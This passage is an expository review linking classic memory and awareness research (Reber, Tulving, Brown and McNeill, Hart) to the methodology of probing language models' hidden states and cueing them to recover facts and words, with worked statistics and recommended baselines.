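Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions for a claim that someone has learned something unconsciously. The information criterion requires the test of awareness to target the same information that produces the person's performance. The sensitivity criterion requires it to detect that information at least as well as the test of performance does. Unless both are met, failing the test of awareness is very little evidence that the learning was unconscious.

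They applied these criteria to artificial grammar learning, which Arthur Reber began studying in the 1960s. Participants first study strings of letters that follow the rules of an invented grammar. They can then tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, often with 60 to 70% accuracy, although they can't state the rules. Reber took this as evidence that they had learned the rules unconsciously.

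Participants in artificial grammar experiments may never have learned the rules. Suppose the pair VX appears in many of the grammatical strings and the pair XT in none. Someone who has noticed only this can reject many ungrammatical strings. They could not state the rules of the grammar when the experimenter asked, but they could have reported the letter pairs if asked about them. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had participants mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marked parts predicted how accurately each person classified the strings. Reber and colleagues disputed the analysis. In 1990, Perruchet and Pacteau showed some participants only pairs of letters and found that they classified most strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings.

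Asking participants to state the rules also fails the sensitivity criterion. A participant who has picked up dozens of small regularities without being sure of any of them might leave them all out of a description and still use them when choosing between two strings. A fairer test of awareness would show participants letter pairs and ask which ones look familiar.

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) came closer to a matched pair of tests. They showed people irregular shapes for one millisecond each, then pairs consisting of an old shape and a new one. When asked which shape had appeared before, people chose the old one 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked which shape they liked better, they chose the old one 60% of the time. Both tests were forced choices of the same kind, so neither a strict criterion nor an easier format explains the difference. Participants may still have had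 a conscious clue, such as finding the old shapes easier to take in, without realizing it was a sign of having seen them.

Both criteria apply to probes. Many probes predict whether a model's answer will be correct. An answer such as "Paris" doesn't include an estimate of whether it is correct, so comparing the probe with the answer alone fails the information criterion. The probability the model assigns to the answer is a better match. Comparing a probe's AUC with a model's yes-or-no accuracy fails the sensitivity criterion.

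### A significant result beside a non-significant one

In *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2022), Meyen and colleagues explain how two equally sensitive tests can appear to differ. In a typical priming experiment, a digit or word flashes too briefly for people to report and slightly changes how fast they respond to whatever comes next. Researchers find a significant effect on response times, but when they ask people directly what flashed, the guesses don't differ significantly from chance. They conclude that people process the hidden item better than they can report it, without having tested the difference between the two results.

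Suppose people respond 10 milliseconds faster on average when the hidden item matches the next one, and their response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The sensitivity is

$$d' = \frac{10}{100} = 0.1$$

Over 10,000 trials, half of each kind, the standard error of the average difference is

$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5000} + \frac{1}{5000}} = 2 \text{ milliseconds}$$

The effect is five standard errors from zero, and luck would produce one that large less than once in a million experiments.

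Now suppose that people's direct guesses have exactly the same sensitivity. With a neutral criterion, their accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{2}\right) = \Phi(0.05) \approx 0.52$$

In 1,000 trials they would get about 520 right. Guessing gives 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 520 could easily be luck. The researchers would report a highly significant indirect effect and chance performance on the direct test, even though d′ is 0.1 in both.

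We can also see this by using the response times to guess what flashed. Someone who calls every faster-than-average response a match would be right on 52% of trials, the same percentage as the participants. Meyen and colleagues developed a way to estimate sensitivities from published statistics and applied it to 15 influential studies. For many of them, the results no longer supported the original interpretation.

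Small samples make such false gaps more likely. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*. In these studies, people search for a target among similar shapes and get faster at layouts that repeat, apparently without noticing the repetition. Of 181 tests of whether participants could recognize the repeated layouts, about one in five found recognition significantly above chance, compared with about one in 40 expected by luck. Averaged over the studies with enough data, recognition was 0.31 standard deviations above chance.

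A test with 16 participants has only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect that small, and raising that chance to 80% requires more than 80 participants. Most of the "chance" results were therefore what we would expect if participants often recognized the layouts a little. An average above chance undermines the claim that no participants were aware of the repetition, though it doesn't show that all of them were.

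The same mistake is easy to make with a probe. Suppose a probe gets 375 of 500 questions right and the model answers 360 correctly. Whether the probe's lead of 15 is likely to be real depends on how often only one of them is right. If only the probe is right on 40 questions and only the model on 25, the lead is less than two standard deviations, because $\sqrt{40+25}$ is about 8. If the counts are 20 and 5, the same lead is three standard deviations and probably real. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to judge the lead.

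Researchers can compare AUCs with a paired bootstrap. *Confidence Without Cause*, the study of physics shortcuts, drew groups of problems at random with replacement, scored the probe and a rival predictor on the same draw, and recorded the difference in AUC. Repeating this 10,000 times gave an interval for the difference.

### What a probe may be reading

The information criterion also applies to the probe, because it may have learned something other than the property named in its labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for the method of Burns and colleagues, which has no labels. The method shows the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe assigns the two versions the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimizes

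$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe can meet both conditions for every question by tracking any feature of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana. It outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ if the question has the feature, and the reverse if it doesn't. A probe can therefore get a perfect score even if its output contains no information about the answers.

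Farquhar and colleagues also saw this in practice when they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and in many runs they distinguished the two added words perfectly. When the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice liked or disliked the movie, the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion.

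Labels prevent this only if they separate correctness from everything that tends to accompany it, such as the date of an event. In Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47% of factual questions about events from before its training data ended, and 19.5% of those about later events. A probe could therefore predict correctness fairly well just by detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei added obscure questions about older events, which the model often got wrong, and compared the probe with four classifiers that had no access to the hidden states. These used the question's words, its length and other simple features, its subject area, and whether its category was well-known, obscure or recent.

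The probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, and 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions alone. The overall comparison also slightly favors the probe, because Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four classifiers, and the highest of 29 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of four. A different probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, led by 7.4 points. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so the late hidden states must reflect this, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on the world.

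The correctness result did not hold for every model. On the PopQA question set, the probe's lead was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model larger than the Llama one had a lead of only 5.8. Kazei suggests the cause is a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. But a classifier that counts words has no information about which singers or villages are famous, while almost any language model does. The 24.9 points could come partly from this general familiarity, and Kazei had no baseline that would detect it.

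*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examines question difficulty in Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin gave the model logic puzzles and trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. (An earlier version of the test cut the text just before the final-answer line, but an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then.) The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

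Token probabilities carry little information about how hard a puzzle is, so that large gap may overstate the probe's advantage. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including the length of the proof and of the prompt. The baseline's AUC was then 0.681 and the probe's was 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, so the hidden states may add information, although the interval for the gain (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero.

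A better way to rule out difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. But a simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe also scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner, but only 52% of the time otherwise. It may have been detecting that the model was about to answer early, and early answers to these puzzles were usually wrong. On a second version of the model and on school mathematics problems, the same comparison was too imprecise to show whether the probe beat chance.

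Topic can inflate a score in the same way. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a probe had an AUC of 0.820 on 15 new groups of physics problems, but only 0.667 to 0.688 among problems with the same type of distracting detail. Some types mislead the model much more often than others, so a probe's ability to recognize the type can account for part of its score.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

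Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks, in which words get random labels, to address a different problem, that a probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the hidden states already encode. In their main example, a linear probe and a more complex one both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On the random labels, the linear probe got about 71% and the complex one about 93%. The complex probe was so good at memorizing words that its 97% accuracy was weak evidence of what the hidden states encode.

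The control works because the same words appear in training and testing. If every test question is new, a probe trained on random labels has nothing useful to memorize and should score at chance. A higher score suggests a flaw in the experiment, such as versions of one question appearing in both the training and test sets. Kirin ran this check on a task where probes picked the best of several candidate answers. Chance was 28%, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, and Kirin did not find out why. The weakest real probe scored 40%, which is 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

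Neither check can show whether a probe detects difficulty instead of correctness. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both, so a probe that detects only difficulty would pass easily.

### Another model's hidden states

The strongest text baseline is another language model given the same question, because it detects names, topics and difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues used this baseline, comparing probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's hidden states. The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

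On the full sets, Llama and Qwen had no advantage when predicting themselves. Gemma had a small advantage on factual questions, about 0.02 in AUC, but its hidden states were usually also the best for predicting the other models, so the advantage may come from richer information about the questions in general. The Llama result also casts doubt on Kazei's 24.9 points. Ashuach and colleagues used a larger Llama model and mostly different questions, but their result shows that a probe can be very accurate without using anything specific to the model that answers.

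The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed is usually right about Llama too. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. They found no such advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as we would expect if it came from the model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, the fact.

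So models have only a little private information about whether they will get a fact right. The 5% that Ashuach and colleagues report is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the own-model probe closes. Their percentages imply that the probe's AUC on these questions was only about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 on the full sets. Questions on which the models differ are probably borderline and hard to predict by any method, but the drop still suggests that most of the usual score comes from information about which questions are hard in general.

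Ashuach and colleagues also added a model with 32 billion parameters, using it both as a prediction target and as a source of hidden states. With this model included, the advantage remained for all four models on two of the three factual sets, but on the third it was statistically clear for only one model.

Probes can do equally well on two models because both models have the information. If a probe can read the capital of France from both models' hidden states, for example, both have most likely learned it. The comparison tests whether a model has information about *itself* that another model lacks, which is what people usually mean when they say a model knows it is about to be wrong.

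### Comparisons that a claim about a probe must report

Every comparison below should use the same test questions and the same measure for the probe and whatever it is compared with, and should report an uncertainty interval for the difference between their scores.

| Compare the probe with | Otherwise the result may reflect |
|---|---|
| The model's output margin or answer probabilities | A misplaced cutoff or a less sensitive test |
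| A classifier that uses the question's text, topic, date and difficulty | Which questions are hard |
| A classifier that uses the text the model has written so far | Visible signs such as length, format or an answer already given |
| The same probe within one topic, or between answers to one question | Differences between topics or questions |
| A probe with shuffled labels or a control task | Memorization, or leakage between training and test data |
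| A probe on another model's hidden states, including questions on which the two models differ | Information that any capable reader of the question would have |

The row for text the model has written applies only when the probe reads hidden states produced after the model starts answering. Villuri and colleagues' probes failed this comparison when the models wrote their own conclusions.

Which of the other comparisons matter most depends on the claim. Someone who wants a warning that an answer is likely to be wrong can use a probe that detects difficulty, though a text classifier that needs less compute may work as well. Someone who claims that the model has the right answer but fails to give it most needs to compare the probe with the model's output, on questions where the probe has to choose between specific answers. Someone who claims that the model can tell when it is wrong needs the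 comparison with other models. The evidence for that claim so far is a small advantage on factual questions.

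## Tip-of-the-tongue states, cues and recognition

Someone who fails to recall a word may have lost it, or may still have it but be unable to find it. Psychologists call a memory available if it is stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under current conditions. Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966) showed that people can have many more words stored than they can retrieve under given conditions.

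In one experiment, 929 high-school students heard lists of words under category names, such as "weapons: bomb, cannon", and had to remember the words but not the categories. At the test, half the students got only blank lines to fill in, while the other half also got the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16.

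Both groups had done the same thing until the test began, so they should have had about the same number of words in memory. The students with blank lines must have stored many words that they couldn't retrieve. They recalled more words when they later got the category names too.

A category name also helps people guess, since someone who sees "crimes" might write "theft" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated this effect on a list where the names helped relatively little. Students who saw the names wrote down 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students who didn't. Given only a category, people think of any particular word on that list about 5% of the time. If the extra words were all guesses, about 0.16 of them would be correct, but the students actually wrote 1.7 more correct words.

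Tulving and Pearlstone didn't rely on recognition, because a recognition test supplies the whole word. An experimenter can find out whether people have stored enough to produce a word only by asking them to produce it.

Words can also come back without a hint. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving had people recall the same list three times in a row, and only about half the words came up all three times. An experimenter who gives a hint on the second attempt therefore needs to know how many more words people would have recalled on that attempt without it.

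### Words on the tip of the tongue

For *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "nepotism" and "sampan". Students who felt sure they knew a word but couldn't produce it guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any similar words that came to mind. This happened 360 times. In 233 of those cases, the student either recognized the word when the experimenters read it out or came up with a different word that they had been looking for.

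In those cases, the students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. The words they listed as similar in meaning started with that letter 8% of the time. They also got the number of syllables right 57% of the time, compared with 20% for the words of similar meaning. Students who were trying to think of "sampan" came up with "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong", as well as "barge" and "houseboat".

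Some of this apparent partial knowledge may be general knowledge of the language. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) found in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know* that people could detect parts of a word even when they said they didn't know it. Their *Examination of the letter serial position effect* attributes some correct guesses about later letters to a sense of which letters are common in those positions. A correct guess about part of a word is therefore weak evidence that the person has stored the word.

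*A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people have these states about once a week and find the word during the experience about half the time. Burke, MacKay and colleagues proposed in 1991 that the states come from weak connections between a word and its sounds. On this transmission-deficit account, many connections lead to a word's meaning, but its sounds often depend on single connections, which weaken with age and disuse. On the older blocking account, a similar word comes to mind first and keeps the person from retrieving the right one.

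The main evidence for blocking was an experiment by Jones, in which people had more tip-of-the-tongue states when a question came with a word that sounded like the answer. But Jones always used the same questions with the similar-sounding words, and two later studies found that those questions caused more of these states no matter which word came with them. Maylor's *Age, blocking and the tip of the tongue state* (1990) also reports more states after similar-sounding words in people aged 52 to 78, though the effect was weaker in the older participants.

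James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, found that people retrieve a word more easily after reading words that share its sounds. Participants read ten words aloud and rated how hard they were to pronounce, supposedly as a separate task, before answering a question. On half the trials, five of the ten words shared sounds with the answer. For example, the words before a question whose answer was "abdicate" included "abstract", "indigent" and "truncate". On these trials, participants answered more questions correctly and had fewer tip-of-the-tongue states. When participants read the words after failing to answer, the shared sounds helped only if they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state.

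These results fit the transmission-deficit account, in which saying the sounds strengthens the weak connections. The account explains age differences less well. People who know more words have more words to get stuck on, and in *Impact of knowledge and age on tip-of-the-tongue rates*, older adults had more tip-of-the-tongue states, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much people knew.

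Experimenters before James and Burke had given people the first letter of the answer, which helped them recall it but also let them search for it deliberately. Someone who knows that a word starts with A can run through words that start with A, or reject a candidate that starts with R. James and Burke made this kind of search very difficult by hiding the words that shared sounds with the answer among other words. Most cueing experiments on language models give the hint openly, so they leave the search possible.

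### Facts that models encode but do not recall

Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that one can or will remember something. Researchers can study whether information is available in a language model without deciding whether the model has that feeling.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence. They also tried the same passage with a question at the end. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two were direct questions, which follow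 the order of the source text (where did Oasis play its first gig?), and two were reverse questions (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

Each model answered every question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, leaving out the few that could not be graded, then a fact $f$ is

$$\text{encoded if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f \qquad\qquad \text{known if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

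where $E_f$ contains the two tasks with the passage and $Q_f$ the four questions without it.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. These percentages may be different for newer models. Larger models mostly encoded more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became more common.

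The definitions account for some of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all of four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one task, independently of the others. Then $1 - 0.1^2$, or 99%, of the facts would count as encoded and $0.9^4$, or 66%, as known. About a third of the facts would look like recall failures, even though the model was equally likely to pass every task.

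Recall varied with the direction of the question and the rarity of the fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from obscure pages. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

The original passage averages over 100 words, which may help a model guess the answer as well as recall it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and they didn't let models think during these tasks. These precautions make guessing less likely, but the researchers had no version of each model trained without the fact, which would have shown how often the passage alone is enough.

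Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't directly know, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. They thought it unlikely that models were working out the answers from other facts, because each question concerned a single fact. The comparison is imprecise for the strongest models because they left only about 43 to 108 of the 2,150 facts unencoded.

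### The reversal curse

GPT-5's lower score on reverse questions is an example of what Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2024. They found that a model trained on sentences like "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. A common explanation is that models learn by predicting the next token, so a sentence that starts with "Oasis" and ends with "the Boardwalk" trains the model to produce the club's name when given the band's, but not the reverse.

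Calderon and colleagues found that when models had to choose among several answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them. They infer that the models have stored the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them.

However, a multiple-choice question lets the model work forward. If Oasis is one of the four options, the model can check whether the Boardwalk fits each band, which requires only the connection from Oasis to the Boardwalk. Thinking could help in the same way, because a model can list several Manchester bands and check each one. This would explain why thinking helped GPT-5 more with reverse questions (19 points) than with direct ones (12 points). The multiple-choice results therefore show that the model has stored the fact in at least one direction, but not necessarily in both.

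### A word a model could not name

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined Tulving's distinction and the first-letter cue in an experiment on language models. They gave six models definitions of 1,503 English words and 903 Chinese words and asked for the word that matched each definition. Each model had 21 attempts per word. In one attempt it always picked the most likely token, and in the other 20 it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

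Researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, a definition describing the belief that countries should conduct their foreign relations on their own, without consulting others. The right answer was "unilateralism", but the model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When the researchers offered it four words to choose from, it chose "unilateralism" in all four orders they tried. When they told it that the word began with U, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 attempts. It never did so in 20 attempts without the letter or in 20 with a wrong letter.

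Few cases were this clear. Depending on the model, 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese words never appeared in 21 attempts. The researchers then tried three things on the failures, with 20 more random attempts for each:

| Share of failures in which the word then appeared | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
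| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The first row corrects for words the model would have recovered without a hint, a correction that the repeated recall tests suggested was needed. A model that produces a word in 10% of its attempts will still miss it 20 times in a row about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), so some of the "failures" are words it would have produced with more attempts. After subtracting these, giving the correct letter still raised recovery by 50 percentage points for the English words and 30 points for the Chinese ones.

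Ambiguous definitions could also produce this result. If "isolationism" fits the definition as well as "unilateralism" does, the letter only identifies which of two good answers the researchers wanted. Three people checked the English failures, and at least two of them agreed that the definition had a single right answer in only 330 of 640 cases. On those 330, the correct letter still had the same effect, a gain of 50.5 points.

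When a model reasoned step by step without being given a letter, it recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than it did by simply retrying the same number of times, but only 6 points more of the Chinese words. The Chinese results are weaker in other ways too, even though a Chinese character usually gives the model more information about a word than a letter does. The Chinese words came from a Taiwanese dictionary, but the researchers judged how common they were from mainland Chinese texts, so many may have been rarer than they seemed. The weaker results may therefore be due more to the choice of words than to the language.

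### Passing a recognition test without the word

The models recognized most of the words they could not produce. They chose the right word in at least three of the four orders of the options for 88.7% of the English failures and 78.4% of the Chinese ones. In a human study that Xia and colleagues cite, people who couldn't recall the answer to a general-knowledge question picked it from four options 33.7% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The two studies used different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that models may be passing the test differently from people.

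A model can answer a multiple-choice question by choosing whichever option fits the definition best. To see how often this happens, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a wrong word that fit the definition fairly well. Models consistently chose that word in 28 to 41% of cases. When the right answer was present, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. But the right answer also fit the definition better, so part of that difference may still come from choosing the best fit.

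The researchers ran the same tests on 300 facts, 90 of which were products of two-digit numbers, and three out of four models recognized most of the answers they hadn't produced. But a model can choose 3,901 as the product of 47 and 83 because the last digit has to be 1 and no other option ends in 1. Choosing it correctly therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the answer and couldn't retrieve it.

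The first-character cue hardly helped with these facts, recovering 2.0% of the answers that models had recognized but not produced, compared with 1.3% for a wrong character. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that the cue, unlike the recognition test, picks out stored words. This is plausible, but a rough estimate often gives the first digit of a product, so the cue may have given the model little new information.

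A recognition test can also miss words that are available. Given the first letter, models produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognize, compared with 63% of those they had recognized. Memory researchers found long ago that recognition is not always easier than recall. Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* describes an experiment in which people learned pairs of words, then recalled the second word when shown the first more often than they recognized it.

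Xia and colleagues also gave four models a stricter test, in which the options were closer in meaning and the model also had to define the word correctly. For these models, the ratio of recognized to unrecognized failures fell from 10:1 to about 4:1 in English, and from 4.3:1 to 1.7:1 in Chinese. Under the harshest way of counting, unrecognized failures outnumbered recognized ones in Chinese.

Probes that score candidate answers have the same weakness. Gekhman and colleagues used one to find correct answers that models had never produced in 1,000 samples. The researcher supplies the candidates, so this is a recognition test. When the question is who made a particular bus, the probe may rank "Volvo Buses" first because the model has stored the manufacturer or because a bus company is a plausible answer. A cue test on the same questions would show whether the model can produce the full answer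 when given only part of it.

### Starting the answer for the model

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) cued models by putting the first token of the right answer at the start of the response and letting the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. They excluded one-token answers, since the cue would have been the whole answer.

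Supplying the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made every model less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer beginnings of the answer combined. The model was also most uncertain at the first token. Once it had begun an answer, it usually completed that answer, even when the beginning was wrong.

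The cue helped most when the model already ranked the right first token highly. It fixed about two thirds of the errors in which that token ranked second to fifth, but less than a third of those in which more than a thousand tokens ranked higher.

A first token also gives the model information. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris without knowing anything about the 1900 Olympics. To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their cues. For example, if the two answers were Paris and London, they started the answer to each question once with P and once with L. They only compared cases in which the model assigned both starts similar probabilities for that question, within a factor of 2.7, and the correct start was not among its leading candidates.

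The models followed either cue. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions after the correct start and 78% after the wrong one. But on 60 to 67% of questions, the four models in this test were more confident in what they wrote after the correct start than after the wrong one, where 50% would mean no preference. When the researchers took whichever of the two answers Llama 3.1 8B was more confident in, accuracy rose from 15.3% without a cue to 25.3%, compared with 30.1% when it always got the correct start.

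So the models had some information about the answer beyond its type and how likely its first token was, but they may not have had the answer itself. If a question asks who wrote a Norwegian novel, the start of a Norwegian name leads to a more plausible author than the start of an Italian name, even if the model gave both starts the same low probability. A model with only the information that the author is probably Norwegian could then be more confident after the correct start. The preference held for Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers matched answer types more finely, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

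The models were also bad at finding the right start on their own. When the researchers tried 36 possible first characters with Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of them led to a correct answer for two thirds of the questions. But the model was usually still more confident in its original answer, so choosing the answer by confidence didn't help much. This resembles blocking, since the model's higher confidence in a wrong answer keeps the correct one from being chosen.

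### Release or a narrower search

A first letter might help a model name a word in two ways. The model may already connect the definition to the word, and the letter may strengthen that connection enough for the model to produce the word. Or the letter may narrow a search, so that the model only has to find a word that starts with that letter and fits the definition.

A narrower search can produce a large effect by itself. Suppose a model gives "unilateralism" a probability of 0.5% and all words beginning with U, taken together, 5%. If the letter simply removes every other word, the probability of "unilateralism" rises to 0.5/5, or 10%. The chance that it appears at least once in 20 attempts then goes from

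$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.10 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

although the model ranks the U words exactly as it did before. A wrong letter would remove "unilateralism" along with the others, which is also what Xia and colleagues observed.

Several tests were meant to separate the two explanations. In one, models were given the definition and first letter of invented words, and they produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English trials and one of 1,596 Chinese trials. The models were therefore not building words from the letter and the definition. But the prompt asked for a real word, so a search through the model's vocabulary would also have failed to produce the invented words.

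A comparison with real words is more informative. The researchers gave models the first letter of a wrong word that fit the definition as well as the right one. If the letter only narrowed a search for something that fit, the models should have produced both words about equally often. In English, they produced the right word in 62% of cases and the wrong one in 33%. This favors a stored connection between the definition and the right word, but the result is based on only 44 definitions, and the interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 percentage points. In Chinese, the rates were almost the same (32% and 31%).

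If models recover words by searching, a rare first letter should help them more than a common one, because it rules out more alternatives. Models recovered 65% of the English words with the rarest first letters and 56% of those with the most common. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the models search.

Which of the two explanations is right matters less for words than for facts. A model that finds "unilateralism" by searching must still have the word in its vocabulary and know roughly what it means, and Xia and colleagues call that availability. But a model that guesses Paris from a P may never have learned where the 1900 Olympics took place. Sok and colleagues therefore call the errors that their cue corrects "cue-recoverable", and look for separate evidence that the model had stored the answer. When Llama 3.1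 8B had 16 attempts at each question with step-by-step reasoning, it answered correctly at least once for 77% of the cue-recoverable errors, compared with 59% of all its errors. The cue is therefore only moderately good at identifying errors that reasoning can also fix.

Xia and colleagues suggest looking for the word inside the model before giving the cue. A researcher could train a probe to score possible answers from the hidden states and test whether it ranks "unilateralism" above other words that are equally common and fit the definition equally well. If the highest-ranked words are also the ones the model produces when given the letter, the connection was probably there before the cue. Xia and colleagues trained their own probes for a different purpose, to tell recognized failures from unrecognized ones, and only one of eight did better than chance.

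Hiding the cue, as James and Burke did, would be less conclusive with a model than with a person. A researcher could put words that share letters with the answer earlier in the prompt, but the model can attend to all of them when it answers and might use them as hints without being told to.

The clearest test would control what the model has learned. A researcher could train one copy of a model on a few thousand invented facts and another on similar text without those facts, then give both the same cues. The second copy's score would measure how often a model can guess the answer from the cue, and the first copy's lead would show how much comes from learning the facts. To see how much of that was available but not accessible, the researcher would count only the answers that the first copy had failed to produce without a cue, and subtract those that it recovers on a second attempt without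 a cue.

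## The feeling of knowing and what models say about themselves

People who cannot recall an answer often claim they would recognize it. A language model can produce the same claim, and if such claims were reliable, researchers could skip many of the other tests. Psychologists have a standard way to check these claims.

### Hart's experiment and the gamma correlation

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) tested the claim in two experiments with 22 and 16 people. Participants first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions. For each question they had failed, they predicted whether they would recognize the answer, and then they took a multiple-choice test. One question, which Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give as an example, asked for the largest planet in the solar system, and the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart found the predictions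 fairly accurate. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) reports that later studies usually found such predictions better than chance but far from perfect.

As with GY's bets, what matters is whether the confident judgments are the ones that turn out right, not how many there are. The usual score, as HED's *Feeling-of-Knowing Task*, an entry in an online catalog of psychology tasks, notes, is the gamma correlation between predictions and recognition. Here are made-up results for someone who failed to recall 40 answers:

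| | Recognized | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted "I would recognize it" | 14 | 6 |
| Predicted "I would not" | 8 | 12 |

Gamma uses pairs of questions that differ in both the prediction and the outcome. A pair counts in the person's favor if the recognized answer is the one they expected to recognize. There are 14 × 12 = 168 such pairs, and 6 × 8 = 48 pairs that go the other way:

$$G = \frac{168 - 48}{168 + 48} \approx 0.56$$

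A gamma of 1 means a perfect match between feeling of knowing and recognition, 0 means no relation, and a negative gamma means the person recognizes fewer of the answers they felt sure about than of the others.

Gamma ignores ties, which AUC counts as half. The same table has an AUC of 0.65, because 180 of the 396 pairs of a recognized and an unrecognized answer got the same prediction. If this person had said yes to a single question and recognized that answer, gamma would be 1 but the AUC about 0.52. A gamma from a study of people therefore shouldn't be compared directly with a probe's AUC. Neither measure detects overconfidence, since adding 20 points to every rating leaves the order unchanged.

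### Three accounts of the feeling

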